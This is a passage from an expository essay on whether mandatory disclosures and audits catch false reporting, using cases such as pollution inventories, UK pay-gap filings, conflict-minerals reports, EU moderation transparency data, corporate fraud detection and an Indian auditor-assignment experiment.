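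The State Department looked again only after someone outside the normal request process made it do so, and the inspector general then established how its answers had gone wrong. In the FBI's case, the judge both made the bureau look again and established what had gone wrong. A supporter of publication and liability could count the State Department's case as a success for journalists, though they had help from a committee of Congress, which can demand documents.

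### Do the answers match the facts?

These cases came to light because something already looked wrong, so they don't show how often public bodies give false answers. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a sample of answers with facts they had established independently. Such studies are hard to find, and the evidence on accuracy is thin compared with the evidence on whether public bodies reply and how long they take.

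The Indian group's annual study is an example of the second kind. DT Next reports that the latest edition drew mainly on 146 information requests to 29 commissions. It counts appeals, backlogs and cases that commissions sent back. The Straits Times' *Indians demand more info than ever* reports similar figures from government statistics for 2024-25, when public authorities rejected around 58,000 requests, or about 3% of the total. These numbers help identify places where the right to information has broken down, but they don't distinguish true answers from false ones. For example, in a study of speed, an office that replies "we have no records" on the first day will do better than one that spends three weeks finding the records.

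Preston came closer to what is needed by comparing two sets of police figures on the same events and looking for gaps between them. But this involved only one requester and one police force, and the tribunal did not decide which figures were right. A false answer was only one possible cause of the gaps, since the police said the two sets counted different things.

The Straits Times reports that the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, a campaign group in Delhi, found similar discrepancies in the right-to-information statistics in the annual report of India's Central Information Commission. According to Counterview (2026), the text of the report says that the commission imposed penalties of 156,750 rupees in 2024-25 and that officers paid 99,815 of them. A table in the same report puts the total that 2,303 public authorities said they had collected at 453 rupees. Readers could catch this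 because the commission published both figures, and they would have had little reason to doubt the 453 if it had published only the table.

A better study would not be hard to design. A researcher could write three ordinary letters to each of 200 councils, wait a few months, and have a colleague ask each council for all its correspondence with the researcher. Councils might lawfully discard some of the letters in the meantime, so she would also need each council's rules on keeping records. She could then count the councils that left out some or all of the letters they should still have held, but she wouldn't know why, since a careless search and a deliberate omission would look the same.

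This would test only whether councils hand over what they have. To learn whether the records are true, she would have to ask about facts she could check in person. For instance, she could ask when each council last repaired a particular playground, then visit the playground to check.

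## Mandatory public reports that no one audits

Disclosures are easier to compare with other evidence when many organisations must regularly publish the same kind of figure. Researchers and journalists have done this with factories' pollution figures, employers' pay gaps and social media companies' records of the posts they restrict. Official reviewers have also examined what companies report about minerals from war zones. Regulators can act against a company that breaks these duties, but nobody routinely compares the reports with the company's own records before publication.

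### Pollution reports and air monitors

Since the late 1980s, American factories that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals have had to report each year how much they release into the air, water and land. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, where people can look up plants near their homes.

The factories work out these figures themselves. According to the EPA, they use their best available data, which may be estimates rather than measurements. Suppose a plant buys 100 tonnes of solvent, finds 92 tonnes in its products and waste drums, and reports the missing 8 tonnes as released into the air. If it made an honest mistake and overestimated the contents of the drums by 2 tonnes, the true release was 10 tonnes and the report is 20% too low.

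De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, used EPA air monitors as an independent check on the emissions that plants reported. The plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in chemical concentrations.

This kind of comparison is rough. Suppose a plant produces 40% of the chemical that a nearby monitor picks up, and then reports that it has halved its emissions. If the other sources stay the same, the monitor's reading should fall by 20%. A fall of only 2% would be suspicious, but the wind might have changed, or another factory might have expanded. Monitor readings are therefore better evidence that many plants together overstate their reductions than that any one plant's report is wrong.

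De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. Under Benford's law, the share of figures that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and falls steadily to under 5% for 9. Many large sets of figures that range from very small to very large follow this pattern, but guessed or invented figures tend not to.

If the first digits of the monitors' readings for a chemical became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, the first digits in the plants' reports for that chemical should have followed the same pattern. For lead and nitric acid, the plants' reports did not follow it.

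A researcher can run this test without visiting a factory, but it doesn't reveal which figures are wrong or why. An engineer who rounds every estimate to the nearest 5 or 10 tonnes disrupts the pattern, as deliberate lying might. The test can also miss a serious lie. If the true figures follow Benford's law and every plant halves its figures before reporting them, the reported figures will follow it too.

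Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same first-digit law and a change in regulation to study lead reports over time. They found signs that the reports had become more accurate, which they called a puzzle. A bad first-digit result in one period therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that the inventory will always be unreliable.

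The EPA now looks for errors every year. It says the software factories use to file their reports automatically checks for common mistakes. EPA staff then contact plants whose figures look odd. The EPA's examples include large changes in releases, identical releases for several years, and low air emissions from a plant that holds a lot of a volatile chemical. Staff also compare the reports with a separate national database of air emissions and follow up with plants that reported the previous year but have since stopped.

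These checks are well suited to catching careless reporting. A factory that reports exactly the same release three years in a row has probably copied an old form. But a plant that always reports 60% of its true emissions, with normal variation from year to year, could pass every check unless another database held a more accurate figure.

The EPA can punish inaccurate reports as well as ask about them. In January 2024 it fined a company called COIM USA for inaccurate reporting of a hazardous chemical, according to its enforcement page. The agency has also visited plants to see how they calculated their figures, and its *TRI Data Quality Reports* include the results for 1994 and 1995. These visits were voluntary and confidential, so, like incident reporting in aviation, they are more useful for learning about common mistakes than for catching cheats. An auditor with a right to enter could examine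 a plant that would have refused a visit, although experiments on environmental auditors suggest that an auditor's findings may depend on who pays her.

### A pay gap of exactly zero

Each year, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff must publish the gap between men's and women's hourly pay. The first reports were due by April 2018. Full Fact's *Gender pay gap* (2018) reported that over 10,000 employers had responded, and that 78% had a median gap in favour of men.

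The calculation is simple. Suppose a company employs four women, who earn £10, £12, £14 and £20 an hour, and four men, who earn £10, £14, £16 and £40. The women's mean is £14 and the men's is £20, so the mean gap is 30%. The medians are £13 and £15, so the median gap is about 13%. There are rules about whom to count and how to treat bonuses, but two people who carefully apply them to the same payroll should get nearly the same answer.

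Outsiders can't see an employer's payroll. The main safeguard when the employer files its report is a signed statement that the figures are accurate, which at a private company must come from a director or someone of similar rank.

In December 2017 the *Financial Times* noticed that some early figures were hard to believe. One in 20 of the companies that had reported by then had "statistically improbable" gaps, according to the trade magazine Personnel Today. Some reported mean and median gaps that were both exactly 0%. Half of these companies also reported equal numbers of men and women in every quarter of the pay scale, according to HRreview's Kate Palmer.

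A rough calculation shows why this is suspicious. If companies' true mean gaps were spread evenly between −10% and 30%, only about one company in 400 would report a mean gap of 0.0%, since there are about 400 possible values to one decimal place. Fewer still would also have a median gap of zero and equal numbers in all four quarters. An employer with a rigid pay scale could easily have a median gap of zero, but that wouldn't explain the other figures.

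The newspaper wrote to the companies. *Some gender pay gap reporting “statistically improbable”* (Moss, 2017) reports that Hugo Boss, the fashion company, changed its mean gap from 0% to 33%. The newspaper also received the explanation that the company set pay by role rather than gender, which is a misunderstanding of the measure. A company can pay every cleaner the same and every director the same and still have a large pay gap if most of its cleaners are women and most of its directors are men.

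Some of these errors therefore probably came from confusion rather than fraud. Certification did not prevent them, perhaps because the directors who signed made the same mistake or didn't look closely. Personnel Today later mentioned a cheaper remedy, code in the government's reporting website that would flag statistical impossibilities. This would have stopped a company from unknowingly publishing four perfectly balanced quarters and two zeros, but not from reporting a 20% gap as 12%.

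The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the duty. It can investigate employers and, if they refuse to comply, go to court. It knows roughly which employers should have filed, but a plausible wrong figure gives it no reason to investigate.

Enforcement seems to affect whether employers file. The government suspended enforcement for the 2019/20 reports because of the pandemic. CIPD, a professional body for human resources staff, counted 6,918 submissions that year, compared with 10,459 the year before and 10,527 the year after. The pandemic must explain some of the drop. We can't tell from the filings whether employers also took less care over the figures they submitted.

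Employers still need help with the calculations, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) publishes a guide meant to help them avoid "common pitfalls". CIPD points out that the government encourages employers to explain a large gap but doesn't require them to. A reader who sees an odd figure may therefore find nothing else in the report to check it against.

### Minerals that companies cannot trace

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies report on tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, because armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were using the trade in these minerals to pay for war. A company whose products need any of the four must make a reasonable inquiry into which country they came from and file its findings. If the company has reason to think the minerals came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, the SEC's rule also requires due diligence, a more thorough investigation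 of where they came from and who handled them.

The SEC's 2012 rule required an independent audit of the resulting reports in many cases. The auditor had to give an opinion on whether the company had designed its investigation to match a recognised standard, and whether it had done what it described. The auditor did not have to check whether the company was right about the mine. Power's criticism of audits that examine systems instead of results would have applied to these audits even if every company had obtained one.

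Very few did. Industry groups sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their right to free speech. The court upheld most of the rule, but the SEC's staff said that a company would need an audit only if it chose to describe a product as conflict-free. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that filed only the results of the initial inquiry.

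The law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) notes that relief from enforcement remains in effect for some of the due diligence provisions. Companies must still make a good-faith inquiry and disclose what they find. A company thus needs an audit only if it wants to make a favourable claim.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studies samples of these filings. *Conflict Minerals*, GAO's review of the 2023 filings, estimates that 63% of companies reached a preliminary view about where their minerals came from. Of those that then did due diligence, 62% reported that they could not determine the source.

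Earlier reviews show little sign of progress. According to GAO (2016), 67% of the companies that did due diligence for their 2015 filings could not confirm the source of their minerals, and about 97% could not tell whether the minerals had benefited armed groups. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) put the share that failed to find the origin at 44% in 2020, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* put it at 53% in 2022. These figures come from samples with margins of error of up to 10 percentage points, and GAO described the results slightly differently, so the rise since 2020 may not be real.

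Supply chains are long. Suppose a phone maker is five suppliers away from a mine, and each supplier has an independent 90% chance of knowing where its own material came from. The phone maker then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being able to trace the metal back to the mine. It would need to do this for every metal in the phone, and gold smugglers try to hide where their gold came from. Once a smelter has melted ore from several mines together, a laboratory usually can't tell the ores apart.

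Many of these companies are probably telling the truth when they report that they don't know. An auditor could confirm that they had sent questionnaires to their suppliers, but would not learn much more about the mines. Audits would be more useful further down the supply chain. GAO reports that some companies already rely on audit programmes for smelters and refiners, and on schemes that track the minerals.

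An audit also wouldn't help with companies that file nothing. Kavanagh reports in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Some may have closed, merged or changed their products, so the drop doesn't show how many are breaking the rules. To find those companies, the SEC would need to know which companies use these minerals, which is information it is supposed to get from the filings.

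### What counts as a complaint

From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to publish a report in German every six months on how they had handled complaints about illegal posts. The regulator could fine a network for an incorrect, incomplete or late report without proving that the company had lied.

Facebook counted 1,704 complaints in its first report, which covered the first half of 2018. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for not listing all the complaints it had received, according to Clifford Chance (2019). Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) also describes the fault as incomplete information about the number of complaints.

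Facebook users could report a post for breaking the company's own rules or use a special form to complain under the German law. Peukert (2022), in *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, a German law professor's review of the Act, writes that the regulator accused Facebook of hiding the form so well that few people used it. Facebook counted complaints made through the form but not the much larger number of decisions it made under its own rules.

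The 1,704 may have been an accurate count of the forms, but it was a poor guide to how often Germans had complained. YouTube and Twitter, whose forms people used heavily, were handling hundreds of thousands of complaints every six months. An AI developer could similarly keep its count of safety incidents low by requiring employees to report them on a form that hardly anyone knew about.

DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reports that Facebook said the law was unclear and that it might appeal. Its argument was reasonable, because the Act covered 22 specific criminal offences and users who report a post as hate speech usually don't mention the criminal code. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) says that the company's own rules often follow German law. This helps the regulator's case, since many complaints under those rules must also have been about illegal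 posts, though it would have been hard to say exactly how many.

Peukert writes that the case was still pending in October 2021, more than two years after the fine. The fine was the only one to come out of the 1,462 proceedings the regulator had opened by the end of June 2020. Most of these proceedings came from user complaints that a network had failed to remove a post. The regulator's head told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that 32 of the proceedings opened by the end of May 2020 concerned transparency reports.

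### Two accounts of the same moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act produces more evidence because it requires platforms to report their moderation publicly in two places. When a platform removes a post or restricts an account, it must explain the decision to the user and send an entry to a public database. It must also publish regular reports with totals. Like the two sets of police figures in Preston's case, the database and the reports describe the same activity, so outsiders can look for differences between them.

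*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks submitted to the database in its first 100 days, and compared them with the networks' own reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most problems. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and attributed some of the problems to the database's structure, which left platforms a lot of discretion about what to disclose.

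*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no actions in the database as fully automated.

The European Commission tried to fix this with standard templates and instructions for the reports from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested the first reports under the new system against 630 million database entries. The table shows how many times in the second half of 2025 each platform acted on its own initiative against violations of its terms.

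| Platform | Database entries (millions) | Actions in its own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The two counts for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest differ by less than 10%. YouTube's counts nearly match for advertisements but differ by a factor of about 176 for everything else.

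Different labels can't explain all of this. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million database entries to notices from outsiders about illegal content, but only 2,961 actions in its report. Perhaps it put many of its own decisions in the wrong category, but it sent only 2.45 million entries of any kind to the database. Even if all of them belonged in the table, more than 17 million actions would still be missing from the database.

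Trujillo and colleagues caution that such gaps might arise because platforms made mistakes, interpreted the rules differently or counted over different periods. The researchers can't tell which of two conflicting figures is closer to the truth. They also can't detect a decision that is missing from both places, so a company could hide a decision by leaving it out of both.

Some of X's entries are suspicious even without a second count to compare them with. X labelled nearly all its entries as concerning AI-generated or manipulated media, and claimed to have made practically all the decisions without automation on the day the user posted the content. The researchers call this implausible. X's own report was much more detailed and consistent, so they suspect that separate teams prepared the entries and the report.

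YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, but the country's 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about 2 million foreign tourists in an average month add up to only 28.5 million. Google, which owns YouTube, complained that the EU had not explained precisely how to count users, and said that some people might be counted more than once because they use several devices. But Google also wrote in its own report that the number of users should not generally exceed residents plus businesses.

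The new templates also cover how well automated moderation works, and the responses show how a true figure can mislead. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but 52% recall, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. Suppose 100 out of 10 million posts break the rules, and the system catches 52 of them and wrongly flags 2 others. It has made only 50 mistakes, so its accuracy rounds to 100%, even though it missed nearly half of the rule-breaking posts.

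YouTube reported that its system had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for user content. If the recall figure were correct in the usual sense, the system would miss 9,985 of every 10,000 rule-breaking posts. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. The researchers think this difference raises doubts about whether the two recall figures measure the same thing.

These platforms do face audits, because the Act requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year and to give the auditors access to data and premises. Yet many of the problems that researchers found in 2023 were still there in late 2025, after the first audits. The auditors may have reported those problems and the platforms failed to fix them, but either way, requiring audits has not been enough to make the two accounts agree.

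### The errors outsiders can't see

As with freedom of information, most of the known errors were found because something already looked wrong. An employer embarrassed by a pay gap of 20% would be foolish to report exactly zero, so these errors are better evidence of carelessness and bad instructions than of lying. Nobody knows how many plausible but false figures remain in the reports.

The government could find out fairly cheaply how many pay gap reports contain serious errors. Suppose an inspector picked 200 of about 10,000 employers at random, asked for their payroll records and recalculated the gaps. If she found serious errors in 10 of them, she could estimate that 5% of all reports had such errors, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. Employers would also know that they had a 2% chance of being checked each year. That chance is small, but the present chance that anyone will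 recalculate a plausible figure is close to zero.

Verification powers would help a great deal here, because the quantity is well defined and the employer has the records. They would help less with conflict minerals, because a company can't hand over records of a mine it hasn't been able to identify. Facebook's total could be checked only after someone had decided what counted as a complaint, and an auditor who accepted the company's definition might have confirmed the figure of 1,704.

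Automated checks would deal with some of the rest. Trujillo and colleagues want software to test every platform's report against the official templates before publication, and they want clearer definitions of terms such as "automated". The same software could flag a report that lists more users in a country than the country has people. These checks would be much cheaper than an audit, but a dishonest company would also learn from them which figures to avoid.

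### Reports that changed behaviour anyway

Unaudited reports can still do some good. According to GAO's summary of its review of the 2023 filings, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, experts and people in the industry credited the conflict-minerals rule with encouraging companies to track who handles their minerals and with making more people aware that buying these minerals could finance violence. GAO found that peace and security in the DRC had not improved, but more accurate reports might not have changed that either. Kavanagh notes that a company that discovers it has been financing an armed group must report it but faces no sanction for the purchase itself.

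Reported pay gaps barely changed at first. According to CIPD, the typical median gap was 9.4% in both 2017/18 and 2022/23, while the typical mean gap fell from 13.4% to 12.3%. The accounting firm PwC found that the mean gap fell from 11.8% to 11.2% in 2024/25, one of the largest falls so far. PwC suggests that employers have changed their pay structures, hired differently and promoted more women to senior jobs, partly because of outside scrutiny.

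That may be right, but the evidence for the fall comes from the same unaudited reports. If 5% of employers with a true gap of 13% reported zero, the average would be too low by

0.05 × 13 = 0.65 percentage points,

which is slightly more than the whole fall in 2024/25. There is no sign that a new batch of false zeros caused it. With pollution, researchers can at least look at the monitors to see whether the air got cleaner.

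## Audited company accounts: what checking catches and who pays the checker

Company accounts are checked much more closely than British employers' pay gap figures, which no outsider compares with payroll before publication. A company with shares on the US market can't file its annual accounts without an outside auditor's opinion on them, and several other people have a reason or a right to examine them.

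### The path of an invented sale

Suppose Brennock, a listed company that makes machine tools, is about to miss its sales target. In the last week of December a sales manager records a $5 million order that no customer has placed.

Brennock's first safeguard is its internal controls, the routines it uses to keep its records accurate. The accounts department might refuse to record a sale without a shipping note from the warehouse, and another clerk might match customers' payments to invoices. These staff can see almost any record they need, but they work for the people they are checking. A chief executive who wants the $5 million can tell the warehouse to issue the note. In 2002, after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers to assess these controls every year and, at larger companies, requires the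 auditor to give an opinion on them too.

The same Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign a statement with each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it is neither false nor misleading, and that they have told the auditor about any fraud involving managers. They can demand any document from anyone at the company. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation is wilful. Brennock's officers may not know that the order was invented, but the threat of prison gives them a good reason to ask about such a conveniently timed sale.

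The outside auditor can ask for contracts, invoices and bank statements, and she can write to the customer to confirm the order. She cannot search the building or compel anyone to answer, but she can refuse to give a clean opinion, and the Act makes it illegal for the company's officers to mislead her. She examines only a sample of transactions, though she would probably include one as large as $5 million. The manager would be more likely to escape detection with 500 false orders of $10,000 each.

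If the auditor misses the false sale, it goes into the published accounts, which the SEC's staff must review at least once every three years. They normally see only the filing and the company's answers to their letters, so one that fits the other figures will pass. If they become suspicious, the SEC can open a formal investigation and compel people to hand over documents and testify. But it can't pursue every case. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) cites an average of 54 SEC enforcement releases a year on accounting and auditing between 2001 and 2014, compared with 220 class actions by investors. It also notes that the SEC failed to act against the fraudster Bernard Madoff despite six substantive complaints.

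Sarbanes-Oxley also created a body to check the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, and inspects and disciplines the firms (SEC, 2026). Its inspectors can demand the auditor's working papers. If they choose the Brennock audit, they may find that nobody wrote to the customer. They would then criticise the audit firm, but their job is to judge the audit, not to correct Brennock's accounts.

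Investors are usually the last to act on a fraud. When the customer's money never comes and Brennock admits why, its share price falls. Specialist law firms watch for such falls and search the company's past reports for misstatements to sue over. Congress tightened the rules on these lawsuits in 1995, and investors must now produce evidence of their own before they can demand the company's internal documents. Lawsuits are therefore better at punishing a fraud that has begun to surface than at uncovering a hidden one.

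How soon these checks apply to a false figure depends on how often companies report. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies publish results twice a year instead of every quarter, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). If Brennock's manager had invented his sale in January, the officers of a large company would have to certify the figure by about 10 May under current rules, but could wait until about 9 August under the proposal.

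The SEC has proposed letting public companies opt out of quarterly earnings reports. Supporters, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, argue that these reports are a burden and encourage short-term thinking. Some investors reply that the reports make markets more transparent and less volatile, according to McGee, Gillison and Sen's *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*. The plan was still a proposal in late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

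### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Undetected fraud is hard to count, but Dyck and colleagues estimated it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited Enron and roughly one in five large listed American companies.

After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who feared taking on another Enron. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists looking for the next scandal also searched these companies' accounts. Andersen's former clients therefore got far more scrutiny than other companies.

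Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 companies, and 90 companies in each group commit fraud. Normal scrutiny catches 30 of the 90 in the first group, and intense scrutiny catches all 90 in the second. An outsider can't see the 60 undetected frauds in the first group. But if she knows that fraud was equally common in both, she can divide 30 by 90 and conclude that normal scrutiny catches a third of it.

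Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had started by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because these frauds were already under way when the scandal broke, the extra scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

One of their measures covers securities frauds that auditors exposed, directly or by qualifying their opinion on the accounts. There were 21 of these, and the published ratio implies that 7 were at former Andersen clients and 14 at the other companies. The share of frauds detected in normal times is then

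(14 / 2,404) ÷ (7 / 353) = 0.58% ÷ 1.98% = 0.29.

They repeated the calculation for restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published, and got 0.34 after leaving out clerical errors. The figure was 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases and 0.47 for all securities frauds that led to class actions. They trust the first two estimates most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not, for example, a secret agreement to fix prices. Combining those two gives their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that roughly two frauds in three stayed hidden.

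The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. They looked no worse on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, which supports the assumption despite the doubt Enron raises. The difference in detected fraud also disappeared in 2004 to 2006, as expected if extra scrutiny had caused it.

The estimate also assumes that every fraud at a former Andersen client was discovered. If only half were, normal scrutiny would catch a sixth of frauds rather than a third. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat a third as an upper limit on the share of frauds caught.

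The figures could also err in the other direction and make ordinary scrutiny look worse than it was. A new auditor can blame mistakes on its predecessor, so it may have insisted on restating borderline choices that Andersen could reasonably have accepted. The figure for auditor-exposed fraud rests on very few cases. It would be 0.41 with 5 cases at former Andersen clients instead of 7, and it rose to 0.59 when the researchers left out communications and transport companies. The restatement figure, based on 168 cases, hardly changed without those companies. I put more weight on the finding that much fraud goes undetected than on the exact fraction.

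In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% for all such fraud, detected or not, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Using the rate of 0.47 from the class actions would give 7%. These frauds are alleged, since the companies settled and nobody proved intent in court. By the same method, 41% of large companies misstated their accounts in some way beyond clerical error, although many of the misstatements may have mattered little.

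The estimates describe the system as it was before Sarbanes-Oxley took full effect, and the study can't tell whether the Act has reduced fraud since. It does show how little the Act would need to achieve to pay for itself. Complying with it cost companies about $19.9 billion a year. In 2004 American shares were worth $16 trillion, and an average fraud destroyed 15.6% of a company's value. Cutting the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% would therefore save investors

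0.01 × 0.156 × $16 trillion = $25 billion.

A detection probability of one in three is much higher than the 5% in some of the Larkfield examples. By the earlier formula, a penalty of a little over three times the gain should deter a lie. It may not, partly because different people receive the gain and bear the penalty. Brennock's manager gets the bonus, while much of the loss from exposure falls on shareholders who knew nothing about the sale. The officers' personal certification is meant to correct this, which a fine on the company alone would not do.

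### Who exposed the frauds that came out

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who exposed the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 draft, they credited employees with exposing 19% of the cases, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%. Other groups exposed the rest. The shares may have changed a little in the published version, but a 2009 version drew the same conclusion, that detection depends on a wide range of groups rather than on investors, auditors and the SEC.

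A company that had satisfied its auditor was therefore a long way from having proved its honesty. If auditors exposed 14% of the known frauds, and only a third of all frauds became known, they exposed about

0.14 × 0.33 = 5%

of the total. This is a rough figure, because the two studies did not count exactly the same frauds. It is also unfair to auditors in one respect. When an auditor refuses to accept Brennock's invented sale and the company removes it before publishing, there is no scandal to count. Nor can the study say how many managers never tried because they expected an audit. Audits could prevent a great deal of fraud while exposing very little of what remains.

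Access to information and personal incentives help explain who finds fraud. Brennock's warehouse staff know that no machine left the building, so they can tell that the sale is false without any special skill. But they need a reason to speak, since exposing an employer can end a career. Dyck and colleagues report in the summary of their draft that rewards influenced detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits in cases of fraud against the government, where an employee can claim part of what the government recovers. Congress introduced rewards for tips to the SEC in 2010.

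The same summary reports that people whose job is to find fraud discovered 35% of cases before Sarbanes-Oxley and slightly more than 50% after it. The Act might have caused this increase, but auditors and regulators had also just watched Enron and Andersen collapse, which would have made them more careful without any new law.

Audits are still worth requiring. A journalist who suspects Brennock will start from its accounts, and an employee's story is easier to prove if the company has had to keep records fit for an auditor. But a legislature that requires an audit and leaves staff unprotected neglects the group that exposed the most frauds in this count.

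### When factories choose their auditors

Companies still pay their own auditors, as Andersen's clients did. Sarbanes-Oxley gives the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers, and it restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the same client. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

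The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants like these had needed an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who would visit three times, measure the pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the regulator. The other rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

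An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers changed the audit arrangement at about half the plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, regardless of what they reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew what share of readings would be repeated, but not which ones.

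In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at plants that were still choosing their own auditors. These auditors had no warning, so the comparison shows what they did when they expected no check. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot in chimney gases, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading is legal but not low enough to look suspicious. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range.

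Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants were within the limits, while the share the auditors reported was nearly 29 percentage points higher. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Too many of the auditors' dust and soot readings still sat just below the limit, which shows that some auditors were still altering their figures.

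Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. Better auditors volunteering for the new scheme therefore can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Water pollution fell most clearly, by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance.

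The size of the average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the biggest reductions came from plants that were far above them. These plants risked the most severe punishment, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

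The experiment tested several changes together, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central pay or repeat measurements. There are good reasons to think these measures depend on one another. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats her readings. An auditor who expects repeat readings may still skew her report in the plant's favour if her next contract depends on pleasing it. Neither random assignment nor repeat measurement helps if the fee is too low to cover laboratory work.

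Two pieces of weaker evidence suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy had effects of their own. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, although other things might have changed at the same time. When the colleges started visiting the plants that still hired their own auditors, audit firms began to report more accurately if the colleges had recently repeated one of their readings there.

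Large firms that audit American companies differ from the auditors of Gujarati textile mills because they have reputations to lose, investors can sue them, and they do at least open the client's books. But Gujarat also had certificates, rotation and penalties on paper, and they did little while the plants paid the auditors. An AI law that lets a developer select its auditor and set the fee would give the auditor the same incentive to please the client. A rule that the auditor must be "independent" would need to cover who hires the auditor as well as who owns its shares.

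### Do inspections make auditors better?

The PCAOB checks the work of American auditors, somewhat as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and it is also paid from a central fund. Its 2026 budget included a $306 million levy on listed companies and stockbrokers (SEC, 2026). A company that dislikes what the inspectors found can't reduce its payment in response.

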